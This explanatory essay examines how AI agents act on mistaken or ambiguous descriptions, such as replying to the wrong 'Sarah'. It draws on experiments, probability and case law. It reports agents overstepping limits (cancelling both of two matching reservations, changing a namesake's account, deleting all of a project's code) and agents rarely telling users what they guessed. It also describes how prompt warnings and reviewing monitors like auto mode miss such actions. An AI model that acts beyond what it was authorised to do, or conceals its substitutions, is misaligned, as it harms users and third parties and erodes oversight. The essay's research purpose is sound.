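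A count refutes the claim as well as a full list does, but the earlier agents acted far more often when they had only the count. They had noticed the count, since most gave the right number when Zhao and colleagues asked separately how many reservations fitted, and many mentioned the count in their reasoning before cancelling the reservation they could see.

Opening the second record seems to make agents less likely to act. The earlier agents could fetch it with one more search call. They acted in 8% of the 855 runs where they did so and 74% of the 2,025 runs where they didn't. Cautious agents may be more likely both to open the record and to hold back, but the gap was still about 48 points between runs of the same agent on the same task. Results from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, also support this explanation. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of runs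 in which it opened the second record from 8% to 95%, and reduced the share in which it acted from 95% to 3%. When there was only one match, it still acted in nearly every run.

Even with both matching reservations in view, six of the 36 agents acted in more than half of their runs, and Llama 4 Maverick did so in 98%. When the instruction began with an unambiguous task, such as cancelling Daniel Okafor's reservation, agents became less careful, and 29 of the 36 went ahead with the ambiguous request in at least a third of their runs. In 87% of the runs where they acted, they acted on both matches, so both Sophia Silvas would have lost their flights.

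When the search count showed a second match, the newest models always opened that record and then never acted. When the search returned the first match with no sign of another, they acted almost as often as when only one record matched. A note that other records might match, which didn't show whether any did, made them hold back. But they held back just as much when there was no other record, acting in 4% to 13% of runs.

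Zhao and colleagues also tested 13 earlier agents with an action the agent could undo, so that telling the user could still protect them. Several agents that had held back before now acted more often, but few disclosed anything. Of the 12 that acted when the search counted a second record, 11 told the user about it in at most half of those runs.

### When no lookup can tell the difference

An agent behind a first-match search may have no way of doing better, however capable it is. Zhao and colleagues prove this by comparing two worlds in which the user gives the same instruction. One reservation matches in world *w*, and two match in world *w′*. Suppose every lookup the agent may make returns the same results, with the same probabilities, in both. Write α for the probability that an agent acts before it asks its first question. Then for any agent π,

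α_w(π) = α_w′(π).

The proof takes the agent's moves one at a time. The agent starts with the same instruction in both worlds, so it chooses its first move with the same probabilities. If that move is a lookup, each possible result is as likely in one world as in the other, and so is each record the agent could have afterwards. Its second choice therefore has the same probabilities too, and so on until it acts or asks. An agent that cancels in 95% of cases when one reservation matches will also cancel in 95% when two match. To cancel less often when two match, it would have to ask more often when only one does.

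If the two worlds are nearly alike, the two probabilities can differ by at most the *total variation distance* between the agent's transcripts in those worlds, which is the largest difference in probability that the two worlds give to any set of transcripts. The worlds in the experiment were not perfectly equivalent, because record numbers and other details differed between the conditions. Even so, when the lookup returned only the first match, each earlier agent's rates with one and two records differed by at most 12.5 points.

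The same result limits what a safeguard can do. A warning in the prompt, or a second program that reviews each action, works from the same transcript as the agent. If that transcript is identical whether one record matches or two, the safeguard must reduce acting equally in both cases. Zhao and colleagues tested a line in the system prompt that told agents not to choose for the user if several records or none fitted, or if a record contradicted what the user had said. When the search gave a count, the line cut the earlier agents' acting from 54% to 9%. But only seven of the 36 became properly selective, while 16 rarely acted even on a clear instruction with one match. When the search returned only the first match and no count, the line lowered acting on a single record by more than 20 percentage points for 23 agents, and every agent's rates with one and two records stayed within 9 points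 of each other.

When the results an agent already has don't show whether the description fits, it can find out by asking the user or by running a lookup that returns new information. More reasoning over the same results won't help.

The proof doesn't require two matching records, because the worlds can also differ in what the user means. For example, the user of inbox B might mean Sarah Lee's message because of a phone call that morning. Unless the agent can look up something about the call, it will reply to Priya without asking just as often for this user as for one who means Priya's message.

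### When the user says something about the record

In a second set of 16 tasks, only one record fitted the description, but the user might be wrong about it. The user named the record and gave a reason for the action, as in "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty." The reason was either true or refuted by exactly one detail in the search result, such as a file in the folder. Thirty-one of the earlier agents ran these tasks, and the main results cover the 27 that acted in at least 80% of runs when the reason was true.

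Here a count of the folder's items worked about as well as a list of them. When the claim was false, these agents acted in 28% of runs if the result gave a count of one, and in 29% if it listed the item. When the claim was true, they acted in 95% of runs. The newest models never acted on a false claim.

Zhao and colleagues then removed the second sentence, so the user asked for the deletion without calling the folder empty. With an item in the folder, the agents now acted in about two thirds of runs. That isn't necessarily wrong, since the item contradicts nothing the user said. The comparison does show that agents treat a stated reason as something to check. The agents opened the contents of the folder in 42% of the runs where the user gave a reason and a count contradicted it, against 13% without a stated reason.

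A claim about other records had a different effect. In the Sophia Silva tasks, the researchers had the user say "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva" although the search counted two. Among the 18 agents that reliably acted on a clear instruction, acting rose from 65% to 78%. Over all 31 agents the rise was about 7 points, which could be noise. With the claim added, GLM-4.7 went from opening the second record in 79% of runs to 5%, and from acting in 9% to 95%. The three newest models read both records in every run and never acted, with or without the claim.

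Zhao and colleagues suggest that the earlier agents check a claim about the record they are about to change, but accept what the user says about any other record unless it is in front of them. The averages fit this explanation, but the two sets of tasks also differ in their domains, their wording and what the count refers to, and the researchers say further work has to isolate the cause.

### A customer with a namesake

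Zhao and colleagues tested how much harm a weak lookup does in a fuller task, using the retail part of tau-bench, where the agent looks customers up by name and zip code. No two customers in the original data share both details, so the researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 tasks. They ran 13 earlier agents on each task, with another model playing the customer, for a total of 1,131 conversations per condition.

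They compared four lookups. The original returns only the first match, and a complete version returns every match. A masked version also returns every match, but with part of each street address hidden. The fourth, a street check, returns no account until the customer supplies a street that matches one. The table gives the percentage of conversations with each outcome when the simulated customer knows their own street. The rows for the complete and masked lookups average over both orders of the two customers.

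| Lookup | Changed the namesake's account | Revealed the namesake's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no namesake | – | – | 66.0 |
| Original, namesake first | 25.8 | 92.0 | 11.8 |
| Original, namesake second | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.0 |
| Complete | 4.2 | 30.1 | 54.9 |
| Masked | 0.9 | 7.6 | 64.5 |
| Street check | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.5 |

With the original lookup, the outcome depended on which customer the database stored first. If the namesake came first, the agents nearly always read that profile and mistook it for the account of the person they were talking to. The complete lookup prevented most of the wrong changes, but agents often read both profiles to tell the customers apart and then repeated the namesake's details in the conversation.

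Masking reduced both problems but created another, because the agents asked customers to choose between the partly hidden addresses, which still showed the street names. In 64% of the conversations where this could happen, the agent named the other customer's street. The street check avoided this because the agent never saw the candidates. But it works only if the customer knows the street and answers truthfully, and Zhao and colleagues warn that anyone else who knows the street would also pass, so a real shop would still have to authenticate its customers.

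The newest models did little better with the original lookup. In a version where the simulated customer could not give a street, Claude Opus 5.5 changed the wrong account in 11 of 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 Sol in 7. With the complete lookup, neither model changed the wrong account, but Opus completed only 2 of the tasks and Sol only 9, mostly because they waited for an email address that the customer didn't have. Asking a question helps only if the answer can distinguish the candidates. Under the other lookups, the two models made 14 wrong changes after openly questioning the account. Ten of these came after an answer that could not have distinguished the two customers, and the other four came after an instruction to carry on.

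These rates do not show how often agents change the wrong account in practice, because Zhao and colleagues created every collision. To see how common such lookups are, they surveyed 418 lookup tools from MCP servers, agent toolkits and benchmarks. Only four clearly returned just the first of several possible matches, and three of those were in benchmarks. A milder fault was common among the MCP and toolkit tools that cap the number of results, where 40% (85 tools) gave no sign that more records existed. In 73 of the 85, the underlying service reported that there were more, but the tool dropped this information. Nearly all of the 85 allow at least ten results, so they would list both of two namesakes, but they could leave out the right record when there are many matches. Developers could restore the missing information with a small change, and the researchers propose a standard field for it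 in the protocol.

### Why a single wrong match is harder to notice

In the Sophia Silva and retail experiments, two records fit the description equally well. In inbox B only one message fits, so counting matches doesn't help. The search returns a single match, as it does in the condition with a single reservation, where the newest models acted in 96% to 100% of runs. They were right to act there, but acting on a single match in inbox B would mistakenly send a reply to Sarah Lee.

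The tasks with the folder are a closer comparison, since only one record fits and its contents contradict what the user said. They suggest that agents can notice such a clash when the user states the claim outright. In the email example, the instruction only presupposes that Sarah proposed Thursday, which may matter. Zhao and colleagues cite Sahoo (2026), who found that for one type of request, models made fewer unsupported tool calls when the user asserted an assumption than when the user presupposed it. Neither study tests a description that fits exactly one wrong record, so we can only guess how often agents would notice that the invoice is the wrong one.

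An agent can learn from a search that nothing matches the description, but if the only match is the wrong one, it can tell only by noticing that the match conflicts with the context. In inbox B, the agent has to open the message to see three such conflicts. The message is about an invoice and doesn't propose a Thursday, while the instruction sounds like a reply to an invitation. The message is also three weeks old, and people usually accept a proposed day sooner than that.

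None of these clues is conclusive, and small changes to the example remove them. If Sarah Lee's message had said "I can call on Thursday to go through the invoice", the reply would make sense. A late reply is weak evidence by itself, because people do answer old emails. The agent could also see a clash where there is none, for example if Sarah Lee had proposed the day in an attachment that the agent didn't open. As with the checkers that Wang and colleagues tested, failing to confirm a claim doesn't show that it is false.

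An agent can look for a clash by including more of the instruction in its search. The query `from:sarah thursday` finds nothing in inbox B, so the agent gets an empty result, which is easy to notice, instead of the wrong message. The street check also requires the record to match a second detail from the user. The stricter query will sometimes fail for trivial reasons, such as Sarah writing "the 14th" instead of "Thursday", so the agent should treat an empty result as a reason to read her message rather than as proof that it is the wrong one.

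The agent can also search for "Thursday" without the name, as it could in inbox A. It then has two candidates to compare: Sarah Lee's message, which fits only the name, and Priya's, which fits only the task. After two read-only calls, the agent can see the misfit it had missed and can at least describe the choice to the user.

All of this depends on the instruction containing something besides the description. "Reply to Sarah's email and accept Thursday" gives the agent a day to check, but "Delete Sarah's email" contains no such detail, and the invoice fits it. Unless the earlier conversation or another record offers a clue, the agent cannot distinguish a user who means Priya's message from one who means the invoice. By Zhao and colleagues' proof, it will therefore delete the invoice before asking equally often in both cases.

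## Acting on the thing the user meant

Users describe a target to help the agent find the thing they want acted on. If a user wants Priya's message answered but calls it Sarah's, the agent gives them what they wanted by answering Priya's. Donnellan's listener helps the speaker in the same way by bringing the book from beside the table.

People correct each other's descriptions all the time. Lord Hoffmann, a British judge, gave an example in *Mannai Investment Co Ltd v Eagle Star Life Assurance Co Ltd*, a 1997 lease dispute that Estates Gazette reports in full. An acquaintance asks a man, "And how is Mary?", although his wife's name is Jane. The man knows who the question is about and, to avoid embarrassment, may just answer that she is very well. An agent that couldn't do this would be tiresome to work with, because its users would have to check every name before typing it. Opening the mailbox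 to see who wrote about Thursday could take a user almost as long as sending the reply themselves.

Sarah Lee also loses nothing from the correction, because she never proposed Thursday and isn't waiting for an answer about it. But all of this holds only if the agent is right about what the user meant, which it has to estimate.

### Weighing the context against the name

In inbox B, the task points to Priya's message and the name points to Sarah Lee's. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, combines the two kinds of evidence. Write *m* for a message the user might want and *w* for the words "Sarah's email". Then

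P(m | w) = P(m) × P(w | m) / Σ P(m′) × P(w | m′)

The *prior*, P(m), is the chance that the user wants message *m*, judged on everything except the name. The *likelihood*, P(w | m), is the chance that a user who wants *m* would describe it in these words. The sum covers every message the user might want, so the results add up to 1.

Suppose the agent has read both messages. It gives Priya's a prior of 0.90, because hers is the only one that proposes a Thursday, and Sarah Lee's 0.04, in case the user has spoken to her by phone. The other 0.06 goes to a message that isn't in the inbox, perhaps one from a different Sarah in spam or a second account. People usually get names right, so suppose a user would say "Sarah's email" only 5% of the time when they want Priya's message, and 90% of the time when they want one from a Sarah.

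| Message | Prior | Likelihood of "Sarah's email" | Prior × likelihood | Chance given the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 33% |
| Sarah Lee's | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.036 | 27% |
| Not in the inbox | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.054 | 40% |

Before the agent took the name into account, there was a 90% chance that the user meant Priya's message. That message is now less likely than one the agent has never seen. The context favoured Priya's message over Sarah Lee's by 22.5 to 1, but the name favours Sarah Lee's by 18 to 1, which leaves Priya's only slightly ahead of Sarah Lee's. So strong context alone does not justify the substitution. An agent that reasons "only Priya proposed a Thursday, so the user must mean Priya" has considered the context but not the name.

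Now suppose the agent learns that Priya is the assistant of a Sarah the user works with, and sends out that Sarah's invitations. A user could easily call such a message "Sarah's email", so the likelihood rises from 0.05 to, say, 0.4. The chances become 80% for Priya's message, 8% for Sarah Lee's and 12% for one that isn't in the inbox. The only change is that the agent has found an explanation for the wrong name, perhaps in a staff directory or the signature under Priya's message.

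An empty search result does not establish which message the user meant either. Inbox A has no message from Sarah Lee, so the same numbers give a 45% chance that the user meant Priya's message and a 55% chance that they meant the unseen one. An agent that considers only messages it can see would put the chance for Priya's message at 100%.

The unseen message scores so well partly because its likelihood of 0.9 is based on the assumption that it comes from a Sarah. If it could be from anyone, its likelihood would be much lower. The result depends just as much on the figure for Priya's message. Doubling that figure from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the probability of her message from 33% to 50%, and few people could say whether 0.05 or 0.10 is right for a particular user.

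### Modelling how the user picks words

Psychologists and linguists use the same calculation in *rational speech act* models of how listeners work out what speakers mean. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the approach in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012). Suppose a listener sees a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and a speaker calls one of them "blue". Both blue objects fit, but a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", so the listener should lean towards the blue square.

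In the form that later became standard, the model has three steps. It starts with an imaginary literal listener, L₀, who considers only the things the words fit. The speaker, S, chooses words that would lead this listener to the right thing without too much effort. The actual listener, L₁, applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's choice.

L₀(m | w) ∝ P(m) if w fits m, and 0 otherwise

S(w | m) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(m | w) − cost(w)])

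L₁(m | w) ∝ P(m) × S(w | m)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and α measures how reliably the speaker chooses the best words.

This basic model cannot correct a mistaken description, because it assumes that speakers know the facts about the things they describe. "Sarah's email" doesn't fit Priya's message, so L₀ gives that message a probability of zero. In the model, a speaker who wanted Priya's message would never use those words, so L₁ also gives it a probability of zero, however strongly the context favours it.

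To allow for mistakes, the likelihood has to include what the user might believe. If *b* is a possible set of beliefs about the mailbox, then

P(w | m) = Σ P(b | m) × S(w | m, b)

where the sum runs over the possible beliefs. A user who thinks Priya's message came from Sarah will probably call it "Sarah's email", let's say 90% of the time. The 0.05 in the example then amounts to a chance of about 1 in 18 that the user has this false belief. If Priya is Sarah's assistant, the user might not even be mistaken, since people do call a message Sarah's when somebody else sent it for her.

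### Where the numbers would come from

Frank and Goodman estimated their priors by asking one group of people to guess which object a speaker meant by a word the group didn't know. They calculated the likelihoods from their model instead, which assumes that speakers favour words that fit fewer objects. Multiplying the priors by the likelihoods predicted the guesses of a second group, who knew the word. A third group said which word they would use for an object, and Frank and Goodman compared those answers with the calculated likelihoods.

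Nobody can run such a survey about one user's mailbox, but an agent can base the prior on which messages are recent and unanswered, which of them the requested action makes sense for, and what is in the calendar. If the user says "accept Thursday", the agent should give a high prior to an unanswered message from yesterday that proposes a day.

The likelihood is harder to estimate, because a calculation like Frank and Goodman's assumes that the speaker isn't mistaken. The best source would be the user's past corrections, such as "sorry, I meant Priya" after an agent asked or reported a problem. But these miss every mistake that nobody noticed, and most users won't have made enough corrections to give a reliable rate. The agent can still look for particular reasons for a slip, such as two contacts having similar names or Sarah having been copied in on Priya's message.

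An agent could also ask a language model how likely someone is to use these words for Priya's message. The answer would be a probability for people in general, but the right probability depends on what this user and this agent have already said to each other. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that models keep track of that history. In its experiment, one partner, the director, described 12 baskets with no obvious names, and the other, the matcher, had to pick them out from 16. Each pair did this four times by text chat, with the same baskets.

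Pairs of people matched about 80% of the baskets correctly in the first round and over 90% in the fourth, and used fewer words each time. They settled on short names like "scary rodent", and one director, the person describing the baskets, could refer to a basket as the one they had worked hard on last time. When a person described the baskets to GPT-5.2, accuracy was the lowest of any pairing in the first round and did not improve. An agent is in the same position as GPT-5.2 was here. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 points a round. The model had the whole conversation available each time.

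Zeng and colleagues had turned off the model's reasoning so that it would reply quickly. In follow-up tests between two copies of GPT-5.2 with reasoning on, accuracy stayed between 83% and 100%, although they ran each setting at most twice. Newer models may do better, and none of the tests involved a deliberately false description. But giving an agent access to past conversations does not guarantee that it will use them to work out how the user talks.

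So in practice the numbers will be rough, but they still help an agent see what it has left out, such as the chance that the message is somewhere it hasn't looked.

### A false description does no harm

Judges have had to correct mistaken descriptions for centuries, mostly in wills. They apply the Latin maxim *falsa demonstratio non nocet*, "a false description does no harm." In the maxim's usual form, the judge ignores the false words and upholds the gift if the remaining words still identify one thing.

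In *Allen v. Bowen*, a simple case from the Illinois Supreme Court in 1883, a will described a house and lot in the town of Patoka as lot 19, but it was lot 12. The testator (the person who made the will) had never owned any other house and lot there, so the court could ignore the number. In a textbook example, a testator leaves someone his black horse but owns only a white one, and that person gets the white horse.

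Crossing out the name in the email instruction leaves "Reply to the email and accept Thursday", which fits only Priya's message in the inbox. "Delete Sarah's email" fails the test because "Delete the email" could mean any message. But crossing out the name also discards the evidence it provides, which returns the agent to the prior of 0.90. The agent can use the test to choose a message if the name is wrong, but not to determine whether the name is wrong. The court in the Patoka case could be confident of the mistake because it knew what the testator owned.

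The U.S. Supreme Court took the maxim further in *Patch v. White* (1886). James Walker, who died in 1832, left his eleven-year-old brother Henry "lot numbered six, in square four hundred and three" in Washington, with the buildings on it. Walker had never owned that lot, and it had no buildings. He did own lot 3 in square 406, which had a house where his tenants lived.

The rest of the will supported the idea that Walker had swapped the two numbers. He wrote that he was disposing of his worldly estate, and he left specific property to his mother, his other brothers, his sisters and his son. Lot 3 in square 406 was the only property he hadn't given to someone else. Without it, Henry would have received only a share of some leftover personal property.

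Justice Bradley, for the majority, disregarded the words "six" and "three". The remaining words described a lot in square four hundred and something, with buildings on it, that Walker owned and had left to nobody else. Only one lot fitted that description. Bradley acknowledged that the maxim usually applies only when the remaining words are enough by themselves, but he thought it should also apply when outside facts made it certain both that there was a mistake and what the mistake was.

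An agent needs to establish the same two things. In the Bayesian calculation, the first means that the description is very unlikely to be correct, as it was for Walker, who would hardly have left his brother somebody else's land. The second means that one candidate is far more probable than the others. It helps if the supposed slip is common. Bradley remarked that careful people swap numbers every day, so the likelihood of such a slip was not especially low.

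Four justices dissented. They thought the will was clear, because Washington had exactly one lot 6 in square 403 and anyone could find it on the official map. If Walker had owned that lot, Henry would have received it without dispute. They also doubted the clue about the buildings. In eight other gifts Walker had said what kind of building he meant, such as a two-story brick house, whereas the phrase in Henry's gift was standard legal wording. They accused the majority of filling the blank with "ingenious conjectures" and of making a will for Walker instead of interpreting the one he had made. Finally, they objected that land buyers had been able to read the original wording in the public record for fifty years.

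The objection about the buildings is a useful warning for an agent, which can easily treat a routine phrase as a clue when it already suspects that the user means Priya's message. "Accept Thursday" is a good clue because the user had to choose the day, but "Thanks for this" at the end of an instruction is almost no help in identifying the message.

### The twelfth for the thirteenth

Mannai Investment, the tenant in the 1997 lease case, rented offices in Jermyn Street, London, on ten-year leases that began on 13 January 1992. It could end them early on the third anniversary, 13 January 1995, if it gave at least six months' notice. Rents had fallen, so Mannai wanted to leave. Mannai cited the right clause in its notices but wrote that it was ending the leases on 12 January 1995, one day early. The landlord, Eagle Star, argued that the notices were therefore invalid.

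The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided for Mannai by three judges to two. The majority asked how a reasonable landlord who knew the lease would have understood the notices, and whether anything in them could have misled him. Lord Hoffmann thought the answer was obvious. The landlord would think it too improbable that Mannai wanted to leave on the 12th or not at all, and would see that it wanted to leave on the day it was allowed to.

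English courts had long ruled the other way. They would look at the background if a description fitted nothing, but often refused if it fitted something. In 1802, for instance, a landlord gave a tenant notice to leave a pub called the Waterman's Arms. The parish had no such pub, and the tenant rented the Bricklayer's Arms, so the court read the notice as referring to that. But in 1870 a judge had to interpret a will that named Francis Courtenay Thorpe of Hampton as executor, the person who carries out the will. The testator's old friend was Francis *Corbet* Thorpe, but the judge appointed the friend's twelve-year-old son because he had the name in the will.

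Lord Hoffmann illustrated the old rule with a man who has tickets for himself and a friend to hear Beethoven at London's Festival Hall on 13 January. A week before, he tells the friend he'll see him at the concert on the 12th. If the hall has no concert on the 12th, the old rule lets a court understand that he meant the 13th. If the hall has a Stockhausen concert on the 12th, the rule treats him as referring to that one. Lord Hoffmann called the rule capricious, since the friend would understand him equally well in both cases.

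The two versions of the concert correspond to inboxes A and B. An agent that looks for Priya's message only when the search for Sarah finds nothing is following the old rule. It will notice the mistake only if no unrelated Sarah has ever written to the user.

The majority relied on an earlier case that suggests a limit on which mistakes courts should correct. A landlord gave notice in 1974 and wrote 1973 as the year the lease would end. He obviously hadn't meant a date in the past, and the only year that made sense was 1975. The judge added that if the landlord had written 1976, the notice would probably have failed, because he might have misunderstood his rights and meant 1976. In inbox B, a phone call with Sarah Lee is a similarly plausible alternative explanation.

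Sometimes an obvious mistake has no obvious correction. In *Humber Oil Terminals Trustee Limited v Associated British Ports* (2012), Associated British Ports tried to use the Mannai decision to have its own notice upheld. The court refused because the notice could have referred to any number of dates.

Lord Goff and Lord Jauncey dissented in Mannai. Lord Goff compared the notice to a key that has to fit its lock. The parties had agreed in the lease what kind of notice would end it, so a notice that didn't match would fail even if everyone could see what the sender meant. He pointed out that people had drafted many leases relying on the old rule. Anyone giving notice could also protect themselves easily by naming a date and adding "or whenever the lease allows". A user can similarly write "Sarah's email, the one about Thursday", which gives the agent a second description in case the first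 is wrong.

Lord Jauncey worried that a court could correct any notice, no matter how far it departs from what the clause requires, because someone who gives notice under a clause presumably always intends to comply with it. Agents face a similar problem. Users nearly always intend to refer to something that exists, so an agent that relies on this fact alone can reinterpret any mistaken description to fit something in the mailbox.

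Lord Goff's argument applies less widely, because most users haven't agreed with anyone to describe their email exactly. But some work under rules that do require exactness, such as a company rule that a payment instruction must quote the invoice number. Under that rule, an agent may be sure which invoice the user means and still have no authority to pay it without the number. Lord Hoffmann accepted a similar limit when he said that if the lease had required notice on blue paper, a notice on pink paper would have been useless, however clear its meaning.

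### What judges have that an agent lacks

These judges decided after the event, with nearly all the evidence in front of them. The Supreme Court decided *Patch v. White* more than fifty years after Walker's death. It knew what he had owned and how he had divided it, so there was hardly any chance that he had meant some other property it didn't know about. In inbox B, the corresponding chance is 40%. In both court cases, opposing lawyers also had a strong reason to propose a rival reading. An agent working through a mailbox has no opponent, so it has to think of rival readings itself.

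Judges also could not avoid guessing. Walker was dead, and the lot had to go to someone. The user who typed "Sarah's email" may still be available, so the agent can often ask. The cases therefore support correcting a description when the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt, but they give little support to an agent that has made two searches and found only slightly more reason to choose Priya's message.

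### Three ways to get it wrong

An agent may choose a target because its name looks like a match. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from Anthropic's internal log of coding agent incidents. A user wrote "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent listed the jobs, picked the one with the closest matching name, and tried to delete it. The user may not have meant that job, and it could have belonged to somebody else.

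Similar spelling is useful evidence that the user made a typing error. If someone asks for "the Henderson file" and the folder contains only "Hendersen", they probably mistyped the name. But the user who wrote "cancel my job" hadn't named the job. The word "my" narrowed the choice, and the agent could have checked who had started each job. A similar fact settled *Patch v. White*, where ownership ruled out the lot that matched the numbers.

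Auto mode, a setting in which a second model approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions, is meant to stop such deletions. The second model treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. An email agent that followed this rule strictly would have to ask before replying to Priya, since the user never mentioned her. That would be excessive for a draft, but the rule is easier to defend for deletions on a shared computer, where the owner of the job has no say.

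In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized, auto mode still let 17% through. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the second model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. The second model also doesn't see the results of the agent's searches, so if the user never named a particular job, it can't check whether the agent found that job in a list or made it up.

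An agent can also invent an intention. Suppose a user writes "Pay the March invoice from the printers", and the only unpaid invoice from them is for April. The agent may reason that the user wants the printers paid and has mixed up the months. But the user may have had no particular document in mind and assumed there was a March invoice because there usually is one. In that case there is no mix-up to correct, and an agent that pays the April invoice has made a payment decision for the user. The dissenters in *Patch v. White* made a similar complaint when they said the majority had made a will for Walker.

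Invented intentions are hard to notice because the agent's explanation usually makes sense. In the calculation for inbox B, for example, an agent can invent an intention by ignoring the possibility that the message is somewhere else. The probability that the user meant Priya's message then rises from 33% to 56%, even though the agent has learned nothing new. The list of candidates should include things the agent cannot see and the possibility that the user has nothing specific in mind.

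Finally, the agent may choose the right target but not mention the substitution. The man who answered for Jane when asked about Mary did no harm by keeping quiet, since nothing depended on the name. But if an agent silently replies to Priya, the user goes on believing that Sarah organised the meeting. On Thursday they may write "Tell Sarah I'm running late", and the agent has to guess again, this time at the risk of puzzling Sarah Lee. If the first guess was wrong, the user has no reason to look for the error. The user also won't make corrections that could show the agent how often they mix up names.

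Telling the user about the guess solves this problem only if the agent does it before sending the reply. Afterwards, the user can only apologise to the recipient. Telling the user also doesn't make the guess more likely to be right.

### Evidence that makes a substitution safe

A lookup can change the estimate by ruling out other messages the user might have meant, or by showing why the user attributed Priya's message to Sarah. The next table shows how each changes the figures for inbox B, assuming for simplicity that a thorough search can completely rule out an unseen message.

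| What the agent has found | Priya's | Sarah Lee's | Not in the inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two messages | 33% | 27% | 40% |
| Nothing relevant in spam or the second account | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Priya is Sarah's assistant | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Both of these facts | 91% | 9% | 0% |

Searching elsewhere helps, but it leaves Priya's message barely ahead, because the wrong name is still unexplained. Finding an explanation for the name raises the probability of her message more. Once the agent has both facts, the main alternative is Sarah Lee's message, which it can also investigate. If it finds that the user paid Sarah's invoice last week and she has confirmed the payment, a phone call about settling the invoice on Thursday is much less likely. Lowering the prior for Sarah's message from 0.04 to 0.01 raises the probability of Priya's to about 98%.

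More evidence that Priya's message suits the task would help less than one might expect, because the message already had a prior of 0.90. The doubt comes from the name, so the agent should look for facts about that, such as who Sarah is, how she is connected to Priya, and whether the user has confused the two before.

An agent can be sure which message the user meant and still not know whether someone who is giving up Thursday for Sarah would also do so for Priya. This worry mostly disappears if Priya is Sarah's assistant, because the meeting is then with Sarah and a reply to Priya accepts it.

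The more harm a mistake would do, the higher the figure must be before the agent acts. At 91%, the agent would write to the wrong person about one time in eleven. That error rate is tolerable for a draft the user will read, but not for deleting someone's only copy of a file.

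## Acting on the thing that literally fits

An agent can avoid guessing what a user meant by acting only on things that fit the user's words. In either inbox, it might suspect that the user meant Priya's message, but it would not act on that suspicion.

### What other people can check

Other people can see a user's intention only through the user's words. Suppose an agent pays a supplier and an accountant later asks why. If the instruction was "Pay invoice 118" and the agent paid invoice 118, the accountant can find the answer in the instruction and the payment record. If the agent paid invoice 181 because it thought the user had mixed up the digits, the accountant has to judge how likely the mix-up was, what else the agent knew, and whether it considered other invoices. Asking the user may not help, because a user who regrets a payment has a reason to claim they meant something else.

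Literal compliance is also easier to predict. A user who knows that the agent follows instructions literally can work out what "delete the files in Drafts" will do before typing it. An agent that corrects mistakes may treat the same instruction differently from one day to the next, depending on what it has read. Its corrections can also depend on probabilities that no auditor can verify, such as the chance that this user would call Priya's message "Sarah's email".

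Reports of accidents give this view some support. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 76 of them the agent pursued a different goal from the user's, for example by deleting files that the user wanted to archive. In 50 it did more than the user had asked. One user told an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all of the project's code. An agent that followed its instructions literally would have done none of this. But Zhong and colleagues left out reports in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action, and those are the cases where literal compliance would cause harm. So their counts show that agents overreach, but can't show whether literal compliance would do less harm overall.

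An agent that follows instructions literally still has to interpret them. "Sarah's email" could mean an email from Sarah, an email about her, or her email address. But the choice depends on what people ordinarily mean by the words, and an accountant can judge that about as well as the agent can.

### Where the wording should decide

In an attributive use, such as "Forward this to whoever is on call", the right target is whoever fits the description, because the user has nobody else in mind.

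An agent should also follow the literal wording when the user gives an exact identifier. Many users copy identifiers rather than type them from memory, and a well-designed identifier makes mistakes easy to notice. An international bank account number (IBAN), for example, contains two check digits. To test an IBAN, software moves its first four characters to the end, replaces the letters with numbers, and divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1. Getting one digit wrong changes the number by d × 10ᵏ, where d is between 1 and 9, and swapping two different neighbouring digits changes it by 9d × 10ᵏ, where d is the difference between them. Since 97 is a prime number that doesn't divide 9, d or 10, either mistake changes the remainder and the IBAN fails the test.

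Because an IBAN contains check digits, a mistyped one usually matches no account instead of matching a stranger's. The lot numbers in *Patch v. White* had no such check, so when Walker swapped his numbers, he described a real lot that belonged to someone else. An agent that "corrects" a failed IBAN to the nearest valid one removes this protection.

Finally, other people may have relied on the wording. Suppose an engineer asks to delete the March backups, a manager approves the request, and an agent then finds only April backups. Even if the agent is right that the engineer meant April, it doesn't have the manager's approval to delete those backups. The manager approved deleting only the March backups, perhaps after checking that nobody needed them.

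### Accepting Thursday from an invoice

None of these reasons applies to "Reply to Sarah's email and accept Thursday", because the user has a particular message in mind, "Sarah" is a poor identifier, and nobody else has relied on the name.

If the agent in inbox B replies "Thursday works for me", Sarah Lee may take this as a promise to pay her invoice on Thursday, while Priya may offer the time to someone else. The log looks correct because the agent replied to the only email from a Sarah, so an auditor who compares the target with the name will approve the run.

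However, this agent did not follow the whole instruction, because Sarah Lee had made no Thursday offer to accept. If it had taken every word literally, it would have stopped. It wrote to her because it matched the name without checking that the rest of the instruction fit.

Reading the whole instruction doesn't help with "Delete Sarah's email", because the invoice fits every word of it.

### What software does when nothing fits

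Software can respond to an empty description by doing nothing and reporting success, by returning an error, or by acting on everything.

Doing nothing is correct if the instruction is about *all* the things of some kind. "Delete all emails from Sarah" has the form

∀x (Fx → Dx)

which means that if anything is an email from Sarah, the agent deletes it. If there are no such emails, the agent has complied without deleting anything. Databases work this way. A command to delete every row whose sender is "Sarah" finishes normally when there are none, and reports that it deleted zero rows.

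"Delete Sarah's email" is different because the user believes the email exists. If the agent turns this into the same database command and replies "Done", the user will think a message was deleted when it may still be there under Priya's name. The agent should at least tell the user that the command deleted zero messages.

An error is more useful here. On Linux, `rm notes.txt` deletes a file and reports an error if the file doesn't exist. With the option `-f`, the command ignores missing files and doesn't prompt for confirmation. Programmers often add `-f` so that nothing interrupts a script, but then they get no warning when a file is missing.

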